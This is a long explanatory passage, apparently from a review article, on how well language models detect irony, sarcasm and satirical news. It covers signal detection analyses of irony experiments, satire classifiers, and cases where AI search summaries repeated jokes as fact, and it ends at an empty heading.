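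When models get an irony story wrong, they usually take the remark literally. Cao and colleagues found that literal answers made up more than 84% of errors in both English and Chinese. The original PragMega set can't reveal the opposite error, seeing irony in a sincere remark, because all its irony stories end with an ironic remark. *(RSA)²* (2025) describes an expanded set, PragMega+, that addresses this. It has 50 ironic stories instead of 25, plus a version of each in which the remark is literal.

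### Why stories are easier than posts

A story supplies the facts that the ironic remark contradicts. The reader knows that Nadia's plants are dead, so her praise can't be sincere. If she posted "You've taken such good care of them" online with no photo, a stranger would have to guess whether she meant it.

Hu and colleagues tested how much the stories help by removing them and giving 30 people and the three best models only the remarks and questions. For both groups, accuracy fell more on irony than on any other kind of language tested this way. It fell much less on metaphors and indirect requests. Without a story, readers can still tell that "The investors are squirrels collecting nuts" is a metaphor, but "It is so pleasant here" could be sincere or ironic.

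Stories are also easier because their writers decide what the characters mean and can rewrite anything unclear, so their labels are much more certain than those on posts. The question can help too, because asking what Nadia meant suggests she may have meant something other than what she said.

In April 2023, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on Strachan and colleagues' irony stories, but its March 2023 version did little better than guessing on Gole and Miranskyy's Reddit replies. The two tests differ in many ways, but their results show that a good score on stories doesn't guarantee a good score on posts.

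### Does passing show theory of mind?

Hu and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the models' success. Models may rely on patterns in the wording and have no theory of mind. If so, people might also understand some non-literal language without thinking about anyone's mind. Alternatively, models may have developed a rough theory of mind because it helps them predict text, which is full of descriptions of what people believe and feel. The experiments couldn't show which explanation is right, and the stories weren't designed to require theory of mind.

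One of their results does favour the first explanation. When they shuffled the words of the stories, the models still did reasonably well on most of the tests. Shuffling removes most of the information about who knows what, but keeps the words for pleasant and unpleasant things.

Those words may be enough to answer many irony items. A model could follow the simple rule that praise for something bad that has happened is ironic. This rule gives the right answer for both versions of the story about Nadia, and applying it doesn't require considering what she believes or what she expects Tom to understand.

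A harder item would keep the events the same and change what Nadia knows. Suppose the plants are dead, but she is still abroad and has seen only a photo that Tom took on the first day. She writes to him, "You've taken such good care of them." The rule wrongly labels this ironic, but a reader who tracks her beliefs will see that she is sincere. Guo and colleagues' opera stories similarly change who hears Amy's remark.

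Some models can keep track of beliefs when asked about them directly. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2025), Siy, Keeling and colleagues wrote their own questions about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes about a third. GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level. The rule about praise wouldn't help with such questions, so these models can do more than match pleasant words with unpleasant events. These results don't show whether the models use that ability to interpret irony.

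Part of the dispute is about what "theory of mind" means. In a Chinese review of the research, *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) conclude that GPT-4 performs much like people but works in a fundamentally different way. They base this on how human brains support theory of mind and how people develop it. A model that passes varied and unfamiliar tests has theory of mind if the term means being able to work out what others think, but test scores can't settle the question if it also requires doing so the way people do. Strachan and colleagues claim less than either side, writing only that the models' behaviour is consistent with reasoning about mental states.

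A model that interprets irony well may be worse at producing appropriate remarks. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) asked models to judge whether remarks were appropriate and, on the same items, to produce appropriate ones. Many were much better at judging. People can also notice that a remark is odd without being able to think of a better one, so the gap doesn't prove that models lack theory of mind. But a model that understands an ironic remark might still give someone bad advice about how to answer it.

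## Do models judge irony the way people do?

In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, language models recognised almost every ironic remark, but they also tended to mistake lies for irony. People missed more irony but were much better at recognising when a remark wasn't ironic.

### One remark in fourteen versions

Guo and colleagues took ten short stories from a brain-imaging study of irony and wrote 14 versions of each. In the opera story, Amy always says the same thing: "Tonight we gave a superb performance." In five versions she says it to Cathy, her fellow singer, and only the quality of the evening changes:

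- **Grade 0:** The performance is excellent and the applause is long.
- **Grade 1:** Nothing much goes wrong and the applause is polite.
- **Grade 2:** Amy sings well, but Cathy goes off key in a solo and the applause is brief.
- **Grade 3:** They often sing off key, and people whisper and chuckle.
- **Grade 4:** Amy's voice cracks, Cathy trips over a prop, and people laugh, boo and walk out.

The other nine versions keep the bad singing of grade 3 and add something. Three add a surface cue: quotation marks around "superb", a line break before the remark, or the word "however" before the bad singing. In another, Cathy predicts a superb performance before the show, so Amy's remark echoes her, as the echoic account of irony requires. One adds that both women know how badly the performance went.

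In the remaining four, Amy speaks to someone else. In two, she talks to Bob, who spent the evening in a nearby bar, and one of these states that he knows nothing about the show. In the other two, she lies to the director, and one of these adds that she doesn't want to be blamed.

Each version came with five questions: is the remark ironic, does Amy believe the evening went well, does she want her listener to think so, will the listener think so, and does she expect the listener to think so? Three hundred native speakers of Chinese each read 14 stories and answered on a seven-point scale. Ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, judged all 140 stories and gave each answer as a probability.

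### Separating sensitivity from readiness

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how inclined they are to give one answer over the other. For example, instructions about reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they can tell the guilty from the innocent (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

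Applied to irony, the theory assumes that every story gives the reader some impression of irony, strong or weak. Ironic stories give a stronger impression on average, but some non-ironic stories seem more ironic than some ironic ones. The reader answers "ironic" if the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the reader says "ironic" readily and positive when the reader is reluctant to.

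Both come from the hit rate H (the share of ironic stories called ironic) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of other stories called ironic):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

The formulas also work backwards, as z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. For people, Guo and colleagues report a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.41:

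- z(H) = 0.71 + 0.41 = 1.12, which is a hit rate of about 87%.
- z(F) = −0.71 + 0.41 = −0.30, which is a false-alarm rate of about 38%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a d′ of 2.07 and, according to the appendix, a c of −1.46:

- z(H) = 1.035 + 1.46 = 2.495, which is a hit rate of about 99%.
- z(F) = −1.035 + 1.46 = 0.425, which is a false-alarm rate of about two-thirds.

Gemini seems to have identified all 80 ironic stories. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z-score, so researchers usually subtract half a hit, and using 79.5 out of 80 reproduces Gemini's figures.

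Signal detection theory predicts that if Gemini had kept its sensitivity but used the same criterion as people, it would have had 93% hits and 27% false alarms, better than people on both measures. This prediction holds only if Gemini's false alarms come from a low criterion that is the same for every story.

### What people and models answered

| Accuracy | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
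| Does the speaker believe it? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to believe it? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener believe it? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to believe it? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

Models did better than people on everything except irony. (People's accuracy on irony was 76% when calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates in the appendix, slightly higher than the published figure.) Nearly all of the models' mistakes on irony were false alarms. The rates imply that the ten models together missed 6 of 800 ironic stories but called 430 of 600 non-ironic stories ironic.

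People's irony ratings rose steadily with the grade of failure, from 0.09 when the evening went well to 0.85 when it was a disaster. The models' average was 0.38 at grade 1, where nothing had really gone wrong. It reached 0.93 at grade 2 and hardly rose after that, so one bad solo raised the models' ratings almost as much as an audience walking out.

All three surface cues raised the irony ratings, even the line break, which adds nothing to the meaning. Guo and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on such cues, but their results don't show that models rely on them more than people do. Quotation marks had a smaller effect on models than on people, though the models' ratings were already close to the maximum. The other two cues affected models and people about equally.

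People found the remark more ironic when it echoed Cathy's prediction, while the models' ratings hardly changed. The researchers take this as a sign that models don't process irony as the echoic account describes. But the same ceiling makes the result hard to interpret, because the models' ratings started near 0.93 and had little room to rise.

Lies avoid this problem because they should lower the irony rating. When Amy lied to the director to avoid blame, the models' rating for "she wants to be believed" rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. People's irony ratings also fell sharply, by the equivalent of a drop from 0.75 to 0.25. The models' irony ratings fell much less, by the equivalent of a drop from 0.94 to about 0.87. The models recognise the lie but barely use it when they judge irony, which Guo and colleagues call "intent-irony decoupling".

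### Do models only detect a clash?

Guo and colleagues conclude that models respond to a conflict between the remark and the events rather than to irony. One way to test this is to calculate how a program that responded only to such conflicts would score.

The article doesn't include its answer key, but it counts 80 of the 140 stories as ironic, or eight versions of each story. One sensible reading is that the remark counts as ironic whenever the evening went wrong and Amy is talking to Cathy, and as not ironic at grades 0 and 1, when she talks to Bob, or when she talks to the director.

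A program that answered "ironic" whenever praise followed a failure would get all 80 ironic stories right, along with the 20 at grades 0 and 1. It would misjudge the other 40, where Amy talks to Bob or the director. Its scores are in the last row of the table. The models' accuracies are calculated from their hit and false-alarm rates.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
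| People | 87% | 38% | 1.42 | −0.41 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 67% | 2.07 | −1.46 | 71.4% |
| Grok 4 | 99% | 67% | 1.81 | −1.34 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 68% | 1.76 | −1.36 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 75% | 1.82 | −1.59 | 67.9% |
| "Praise after a failure is ironic" | 99% | 67% | 2.07 | −1.46 | 71.4% |

The rule gets the same scores as Gemini, with the same half-story correction. Gemini's 40 false alarms may not all be on the same stories as the rule's, but most of them probably are. If none of the ten models called the remark ironic when the evening went well, at least 330 of their 430 false alarms must come from the stories with Bob and the director.

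This strongly supports the researchers' view that a clash is enough to explain the irony scores. It also undermines their claim that models are more sensitive to irony than people, because the rule has the same high d′ without using any information about what Amy wants anyone to believe. The models' lead in d′ also depends on only a few stories. Gemini's d′ was 2.07, while Grok 4, with the same number of false alarms and one fewer hit, scored 1.81. With three fewer hits, Gemini would have scored below people. The formulas also assume that impressions of irony vary equally within both groups. Cacioli (2026) found in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that the equivalent assumption failed for all three models he tested on factual questions.

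The negative c therefore need not mean that models are generally biased toward finding irony. The rule has no such bias, but it has the same c because it puts lies and irony in the same class. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help much if a model rates a lie at 0.87 and an ironic remark at 0.93. The appendix to Guo and colleagues' paper shows mostly the reverse bias in the other four tasks, although they write that the same "aggressive" bias appears there. On whether the speaker wants to be believed, for example, all ten models have a positive c, and nine are less inclined than people to answer yes. The best evidence that models do over-read irony is the rating of 0.38 at grade 1, where the remark and the events hardly clash.

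Guo and colleagues' results don't fit their further claim that models lack the second-order theory of mind that irony requires. They tested for this with the question about what the speaker expects the listener to believe, which models answered better than people did. The models apparently had the information they needed to tell a lie from irony but didn't use it.

A model's answers can contradict each other. GPT-4o called 45 of the 60 non-ironic stories ironic. It also judged that the speaker wanted to be believed in 47 of those 60, so it must have given both answers for at least 32 stories. The two answers can't both be right, because someone being ironic wants the listener to notice that the words aren't sincere.

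On other tasks, too, language models can fail to use information they have. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of several models to tell whether a statement containing a negation was true. The classifiers were right almost every time, but several models that had not yet been trained as assistants answered the same question poorly. Further training largely fixed this. Similar training might teach models that lies aren't ironic, though nobody has examined the internal states of models that make this mistake to check whether the problem is the same.

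### The answer key, the prompt and the stories

Some of the "errors" depend on a disputable answer key. Like Mazzarella and Pouscoulous's diner, Amy could be ironic with Bob even though he missed the show, if her tone or expression revealed the irony. The stories don't describe Amy's tone, so "not ironic" is a reasonable answer about Bob but not the only one. The answer is much clearer when Amy lies to the director.

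Grade 2 is doubtful too, because when Amy sings well and Cathy doesn't, "we gave a superb performance" could be an attempt to comfort Cathy. The answer key seems to count it as ironic, so the models' rating of 0.93 earned full marks. Yet the article elsewhere criticises models for reaching such high ratings too early. Before the main experiment, 60 people confirmed that the evenings got worse from grade to grade, but they rated only the outcome, not the irony.

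Every model gave all five ratings at once in response to a single prompt. The prompt defined the irony rating as the probability that the remark "constitutes irony or sarcasm", without mentioning that an ironic speaker wants to be understood. It also included an instruction to keep the irony rating consistent with belief and intent whenever the words differ from the speaker's true attitude. This is also true of lies, so a model could read the instruction as telling it to rate lies as ironic.

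The order of the answers may also matter. The prompt lists irony first, so a model that follows the list answers the question about irony before it writes anything about what the speaker wants, whereas people saw all the questions on one page. The order probably isn't the main cause, because DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern when it reasoned before answering.

Prompts can strongly affect a model's criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that general instructions changed how readily models refused requests more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Laubrock gave models different figures for how common AI-written texts were, and most of the models trained as assistants shifted their answers more than the figures justified. Telling a model that few of the stories are ironic might therefore cut its false alarms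 considerably. A prompt that defined irony as something the listener is meant to notice would better test whether models can tell irony from lying.

The experiment was in Chinese, with stories translated from English and checked by translating them back. Participants and models may have understood the Chinese word for irony somewhat differently, especially if the models learned the concept largely from English text. But language alone probably doesn't explain the results, since the models in Cao and colleagues' study did equally well on irony stories in both languages.

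The choice of stories is a more serious limit. In all ten, someone says something positive about a bad outcome. A man whose shares have lost half their value calls them a worthwhile investment, and a passenger in a broken-down car says they'll arrive on time at this rate. None contains ironic criticism, or irony in a remark that is literally true, which is partly why the clash rule works so well.

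### Over-reading in other studies

Signal detection theory also makes sense of a puzzle in Gole and Miranskyy's tests on Reddit comments, where three versions of GPT-4 from the same year had very different scores. Their accuracy and F1 give the following values:

| GPT-4 version | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 60% | 1.3 | −1.4 |
| June 2023 | 70% | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| November 2023 | 72% | 1.2 | −0.3 |

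The later versions were no better at telling sarcastic comments from sincere ones. They were more accurate because they labelled fewer comments sarcastic. All three were still biased towards that label, but the bias shrank so much within a year that it isn't a fixed property of language models.

GPT-4 Turbo was also more likely than people to label tweet-like posts as sarcastic. With two examples in the prompt, it wrongly flagged 22% of the sincere posts in its sample from SemEval-2022, while a majority of five readers wrongly flagged 14% in the full test set. It also correctly flagged more of the sarcastic posts, 89% compared with 80%, so its d′ was nearly the same as theirs (about 2.0).

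*Irony in Emojis* (2025) found a similar tendency in GPT-4o, which rated emojis as more likely to express irony than people did. Across emojis, the model's ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.28). The clash rule can't explain this result, because an emoji on its own has no events to clash with.

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even if it consistently overrates sarcasm, because correlation ignores a constant difference. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked 211 students and several models to rate sentences such as "I love your shirt, for now" on 40 questions. GPT-4's average ratings mostly correlated with the students' at 0.6 to 0.9. The researchers also compared which sentences each group treated as similar, and the models matched the students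 less well on this measure. With the simpler of two prompts, the small Llama-3.2 model's pattern of similarities among the sarcastic sentences showed no relation to the students'.

Models made the opposite error, taking ironic remarks too literally, in both *(RSA)²* and Cao and colleagues' test. But Cao and colleagues' irony questions seem to give models no chance to report irony where there is none, and many of the literal answers came from models much weaker than those Guo and colleagues tested. Telling models to think about the speaker's mental state reduced literal errors, but on the purpose-written stories many of the remaining errors shifted to other wrong answers.

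Models also miss implied meanings outside irony. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on sentences such as "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". People usually conclude that Paul gets nothing if he doesn't mow it. Many models interpreted "if" strictly logically, which leaves open whether he gets the money anyway.

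*Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on remarks that seem too obvious to mention. If someone says that Anahita thanked her boss and adds that she meant it, people may infer that Anahita's thanks are usually insincere. The models that drew such inferences were mostly large ones that reasoned step by step.

These findings are compatible with over-reading in Guo and colleagues' stories, because those stories state both the bad singing and the praise, and a model only has to compare them. The remark about Anahita contradicts nothing else, so the listener has to wonder why the speaker said it. *TactfulToM* (2025), a test about white lies, found the same contrast within one task. Models were very good at detecting lies that contradicted something explicit, but had trouble inferring deception from the speaker's motives. They did much worse still when they had to explain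 the motive in their own words instead of choosing it from a list.

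## Can models tell satirical news from genuine news?

Trained classifiers separate satirical articles from genuine ones very well when both come from publishers in their training data, but much less well when the publishers are new. Large language models not trained for this task get only moderate scores on single headlines and sentences. Search tools built on these models have also repeated jokes as facts.

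### What a satirical story looks like

The psychologists' irony stories state the facts that the ironic remark contradicts. A satirical news story makes up its own facts and reports them in a serious tone for several paragraphs, so the reader has to notice that the events are absurd. McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, use a German story about the long dispute between YouTube and Gema, which collects royalties for musicians. No single word in the story sounds sarcastic, but in it the two sides finally settle, and Germans may play every music video again as long as the audio is removed.

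Like satire, a hoax presents invented facts in a serious tone, but its writer wants people to believe them. A satirist expects readers to realize that the facts are invented, mainly from the content. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a father who "spends joyful afternoon throwing son around backyard". It comes from *The Onion*, so readers who know that publication is satirical also have the source as a clue.

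That second clue disappears when people share a story without its source. *Fake or Real?* (Saadany, Mohamed and Orăsan, 2020) gives an example from 2015. After the Egyptian army mistook a group of Mexican tourists for terrorists and killed 12 people, two Egyptian talk-show hosts announced that Mexico's president fully understood. The statement came from a satirical website, which had also invented the president's name, "Henrico Iglassios". *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* have also mistaken *Onion* stories for real news.

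### Finding the satirical paragraphs

Early detectors looked for slang, swearing and strange combinations of names. In 2009, for instance, Burfoot and Baldwin used Google searches to check whether the people and organisations in an article normally appear together. Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut (2017) report in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* that these early studies had only about 200 satirical articles each. For their own study, they collected more than 16,000 from 14 websites, along with over 160,000 genuine articles.

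They had noticed that many paragraphs in a satirical article contain no joke and only complete the imitation. Their neural network therefore learns how much weight to give each paragraph, a technique called attention:

1. The network reads the letters and words of paragraph i and turns them into a list of numbers, pᵢ.
2. It gives the paragraph a score, sᵢ, based on pᵢ and on features such as punctuation, length and emotional vocabulary.
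3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). Three paragraphs with scores of 0, 0 and 1 get weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58.
4. It combines the paragraphs in those proportions, d = Σ αᵢpᵢ, and uses the result, plus some features of the whole article, to decide whether the article is satire.

On articles from three satirical sites that were not in the training data, the network had an F1 of 0.915 for satire. Its accuracy was 98.4%, but labelling every article genuine would have given 90.3%. A much simpler program that counted words and two-word phrases had an F1 of 0.864, so vocabulary alone accounts for most of the network's success.

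In one article that Yang and colleagues analysed, about yet another Canadian television version of *Anne of Green Gables*, the network may have responded to quotation marks rather than humour. It gave its highest weight to a paragraph quoting the "world's oldest child psychologist" and its lowest to a bland one about critics of the broadcaster. Those two results fit either explanation, but all four paragraphs with quotations scored at least 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the four without scored at most 0.39. One of the paragraphs without quotations scored 0.04, even though its prediction that the show will appeal to the "corseted and bonnet clad Canadian millennial" is plainly a joke.

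### Comparing two language models

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure absurdity more directly, using the same articles. A language model predicts text more easily when the text resembles what it was trained on. A model trained on genuine news should therefore be poor at predicting a story about impossible events. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one small language model on 67,512 genuine articles and another on 6,358 satirical ones.
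2. Run both models on every sentence of a new article. If a model gave the actual next word a probability of p, its loss on that word is −log p. The average loss over the sentence is the sentence's "surprise score".
3. Calculate the mean, median, variance and range of each model's surprise scores across the article. With the number of sentences, this makes nine numbers.
4. Give the nine numbers to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two classes.

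The method requires a sentence to get a lower surprise score from the model that matches its type. A genuine sentence in which an official declines to comment on some evidence met this requirement, scoring 3.46 with the genuine-news model and 4.55 with the satire model. The satirical sentence "His job is raking the ocean waves flat so the sun can shine through" scored only slightly lower with the satire model, at 6.48 against 6.59. Another satirical sentence, which describes nothing impossible, is about a man who watches celebrity news alone while eating cold cereal. It scored lower with the genuine-news model, at 6.21 against 6.45. The satirical sentences were harder for both models to predict than the genuine one, and the classifier can use that difference too.

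Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.902 on the test articles and call it competitive with Yang's 0.915, but the two figures aren't comparable. Zhang's accuracy of 96.8% fits the other scores only if 0.902 is an average over both classes. In that case, the F1 for satire alone is about 0.82, lower than that of Yang's word-counting program. Some of the performance came from article length. Satirical articles in this collection average 25 sentences, against 32 for genuine ones, and adding the sentence count as an input raised the average F1 from 0.875 to 0.902.

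Saadany and colleagues classified 3,185 satirical and 3,710 genuine political articles in Arabic with up to 98.6% accuracy. They had expected satirists to overuse journalistic clichés such as "stated the spokesman of", but found these equally common in both kinds of article, so a detector could not rely on them. However, all the satire came from two websites and all the genuine news from three broadcasters. They deleted phrases that identified the source, such as the broadcasters' names, but the models may still have relied on other differences between the publishers' styles.

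### Satire or house style?

Most of these datasets label articles by publisher, so everything in *The Onion* counts as satire and everything on CNN counts as genuine. This takes little work and is nearly always correct, but it lets a classifier do well by recognising the publisher rather than the satire. Some of the words that Yang's word-counting program associated with genuine news, such as "com" and "pictured", look more like traces of particular websites than signs that a story is true.

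Yang and colleagues kept the satirical websites used for training out of the test so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing those sites. McHardy and colleagues point out that Yang's team didn't do the same for the genuine publishers. A classifier could therefore learn to recognize CNN and the other large outlets and label everything else satire. It would then do well on a new satirical site but badly on a genuine newspaper it had never seen.

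In *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, Stöckl (2018) tested how well a support vector machine classifies articles from news and satire publishers absent from its training data. He first trained it on a random 80% of about 64,000 German-language articles and tested it on the rest. He then retrained it without articles from the newspaper *Kleine Zeitung* and the satirical site *Die Tagespresse*, and tested it on those articles.

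| | Familiar publishers | Unseen publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 88.2% |
| Satirical articles caught | 95.2% | 75% |
| Genuine articles flagged as satire | 0.1% | about 7% |
| F1 for satire | 0.969 | 0.763 |

The drop is larger than it looks, because satire made up 25% of the second test and only 7% of the first, and a higher share of satire raises F1. If satire had made up 7% of the second test too, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.55. The same type of classifier also identified an article's publisher 98.4% of the time, even though Stöckl had removed author names and publishers' marks. Still, the classifier detected three-quarters of the satire from a site that was not in its training data, so it must have learned something that satirical sites share. The second test included only one new satirical publisher and one new genuine one, and others might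 be easier or harder.

McHardy and colleagues tried to stop a network from learning the publisher at all. They used nearly 330,000 German articles from 4 genuine and 11 satirical publishers. A shared part of the network reads the article and passes its results to two classifiers, one that labels satire and one that names the publisher. Training adjusts the shared part to help the first classifier and hinder the second, which is called adversarial training. If J_s and J_p are the errors of the two classifiers, the shared settings θ change at each step by

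θ ← θ − η (∂J_s/∂θ − λ ∂J_p/∂θ)

where η is the size of the step and λ sets how strongly to hinder the publisher classifier. With λ at 0.2, the F1 for satire hardly changed, going from 0.665 to 0.660. With λ at 0.7 it fell to 0.566, so satire and publisher apparently share some clues.

One example suggests that the method worked as intended. The ordinary network concentrated on "dpo", a spoof of the German news agency dpa that appears only in the satirical paper *Der Postillon*. The adversarial network ignored "dpo" and concentrated on "series of murders", though that phrase isn't an obvious sign of satire either.

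The overall figures are less convincing. Before adversarial training, the publisher classifier was right 55.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 53.9% it would have scored by always naming the most common newspaper. The model therefore had little knowledge of publishers to remove, or at least little that this measure could detect, since satirical sites supplied only 3% of the articles. All the test articles also came from publishers in the training data, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training helps with new publishers.

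### Large models on headlines and sentences

A model that answers a zero-shot prompt can't learn two publishers' styles from the dataset, since it never sees the labels. *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (De Giorgis, Tietz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reports from a summer school, includes one of the first such trials, a small student project from 2023. The students took 100 headlines from a dataset by Misra and Arora, which, like the Hinglish headlines, takes its satire from *The Onion* and the rest from *HuffPost*. They gave ChatGPT the whole shuffled list and asked which headlines were sarcastic.

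ChatGPT correctly classified 28 of the 50 *Onion* headlines and 43 of the 50 *HuffPost* headlines, for an accuracy of 71%. Systems trained on the dataset, which could learn the publishers' styles, had reached 85% and 90%. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly missed jokes, whereas the newer models in Guo and colleagues' irony experiment mostly mislabelled non-ironic text as ironic. ChatGPT missed the joke in "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky" and, when asked about it, described the headline as a straightforward and obvious observation, although its obviousness is the joke. The wording of the question may have contributed, because a deadpan headline like this one is satirical without being sarcastic in the usual sense.

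Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a harder test in Romanian in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. They used single sentences from satirical and regular news. People had labelled each sentence individually, so its label doesn't simply depend on its publisher. Generic tags replace the names of people, places and organisations. The team also translated parts of the sentences into English, German, French or Italian, because many Romanians abroad mix languages. For a smaller test set, annotators selected 391 good mixed-language versions.

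| Macro F1 | Romanian, zero-shot | Romanian, fine-tuned | Mixed languages, zero-shot | Mixed languages, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.499 | 0.743 | 0.361 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.618 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.713 | – | 0.596 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.681 | – | 0.581 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 0.611 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 0.583 | – |

Gemma 4 did much better than Gemma 3, but GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5. The mixed-language test set can't distinguish models with scores this close, because all 391 items are versions of at most 50 original sentences, and a few difficult originals could shift every score. Mixing languages also made some models label almost all genuine sentences satirical. When random words were replaced with translations, Gemma 3 labelled 98% of the genuine sentences satirical, up from 76%. GPT-5 mini's rate stayed between 26%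 and 30% with every mixing method.

Removing the names keeps a model from treating certain politicians as a sign of satire, but it can also remove the joke. "Pope Francis opens a nightclub" is obviously absurd, while "someone opens a nightclub" could be genuine news. Each sentence is also shown without the headline or the rest of the story. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra would do on a complete article. Smădu and colleagues give no human scores on the same sentences.

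### Satire and misinformation

Some researchers want to separate satire from deliberate misinformation rather than from genuine news, so that a filter for one doesn't remove the other. *WISE* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2026) compared ten encoder models on 20,000 Reddit post titles. Half were satire or parody and half were misleading or manipulated content, with no genuine news.

MiniLM, a compact model, had the highest accuracy at 87.6%, followed by RoBERTa at 87.4%. Chhetri and colleagues present this as a small model outperforming a larger one, but RoBERTa's accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so the two are effectively tied. TinyBERT, with only 4.4 million parameters, reached 82.4%. A model that small can't store much knowledge about the world, so much of the difference between the two kinds of title must lie in their wording. All the titles came from one website, and the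 researchers caution that the results may not apply to others.

### Explaining the joke

A model can also label an article correctly without understanding what it mocks. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) told models that articles from *The Onion* and an Australian counterpart, *The Betoota Advocate*, were satirical. They then asked what real event, person or habit each article was about, and how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5.

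With an ordinary prompt on the Australian articles, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.5 for identifying the target and almost 5 for the explanation. Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.0 for the target. They often restated the invented people and events as if they were real, even though the prompt labelled the article as satire. The marks for the target are fairly trustworthy, since three human annotators agreed well on a sample and their marks correlated with Gemini's. The near-perfect marks for explanations are less trustworthy, because the annotators agreed poorly on those and Gemini had no reference answers to check them against.

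### Headlines newer than the training data

A model may also recognise an *Onion* headline because its training data included the headline alongside the paper's name. The best protection is to test the model only on headlines published after its training data ends. None of these studies did that, and no such test of a current model seems to have been published. The test would need headlines from several satirical and several genuine publishers, or a model could still rely on a publisher's style.

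Another reason new headlines would be harder is that satire refers to recent events, and a model that doesn't know about them has trouble judging what is absurd. Genuine news can also sound made up to anyone who hasn't followed recent events. A model with web search could look up the background, but it might also find the original article and its publisher, so a fair test would have to block those pages.

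### Google's AI Overviews and the rocks

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon found that a search for how many rocks to eat each day returned advice, attributed to "UC Berkeley geologists," to eat at least one small rock. Molloy (2024), in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion*, traced the advice to an *Onion* article from 2021. According to another answer, which Fortune (2024) quoted, the right rocks contain minerals important for the body.

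Google explained the error in a blog post, Google's *AI Overviews*. Almost nobody had asked the question before, and hardly any serious pages discuss it, a situation known as a "data void". A geological software company had republished the joke on its website. The search system found that page, and the summary repeated the joke.

The republication removed the clue that human readers rely on most, since a geology company's website looks like a sensible place to learn about rocks. That explains why the system chose the page, but not why it repeated advice that is absurd wherever it appears. Google had designed AI Overviews to show only information that top search results support, and a summary that repeats a joke can meet that standard.

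Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and humour, and limits on forum posts, one of which had led to advice to put glue on pizza. The company gave no figures on how well the changes worked for satire. It reported that fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries produced a summary that broke its content policies, but those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so a harmless falsehood wouldn't count.

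Similar mistakes have continued. In 2025 an AI Overview stated that the Welsh town of Cwmbran held a world record for roundabouts. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* reports that the journalist Ben Black had invented the record for April Fools' Day in 2020. According to TechSpot, Black marked the article as a joke the next day, but a larger publication still ran the story as news and refused to take it down. The Decoder describes an overview that presented "Kyloren syndrome" as a real disease and included details of how mothers pass it to their children. A blogger had made up the disease years earlier to expose poor standards at scientific journals.

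AInauten's *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* reports that by June 2026, Futurism had found at least 20 overviews that treated monsters and haunted objects from the SCP Foundation as real. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative horror-writing project whose stories take the form of official case files. Like satirical news, the SCP stories, the roundabouts and the disease all imitate a serious form and depend on readers knowing where they come from.

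In 2024, Meta's AI summarised the comments under a story from *The Needling*, a satirical site in Seattle. It wrote that some were humorous and others "skeptical about the report's claims". GeekWire took this as proof that the AI hadn't recognised the satire. The summary may well have described the comments accurately, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought the story was a disputed news report.

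## Can models recognise an unreliable narrator?

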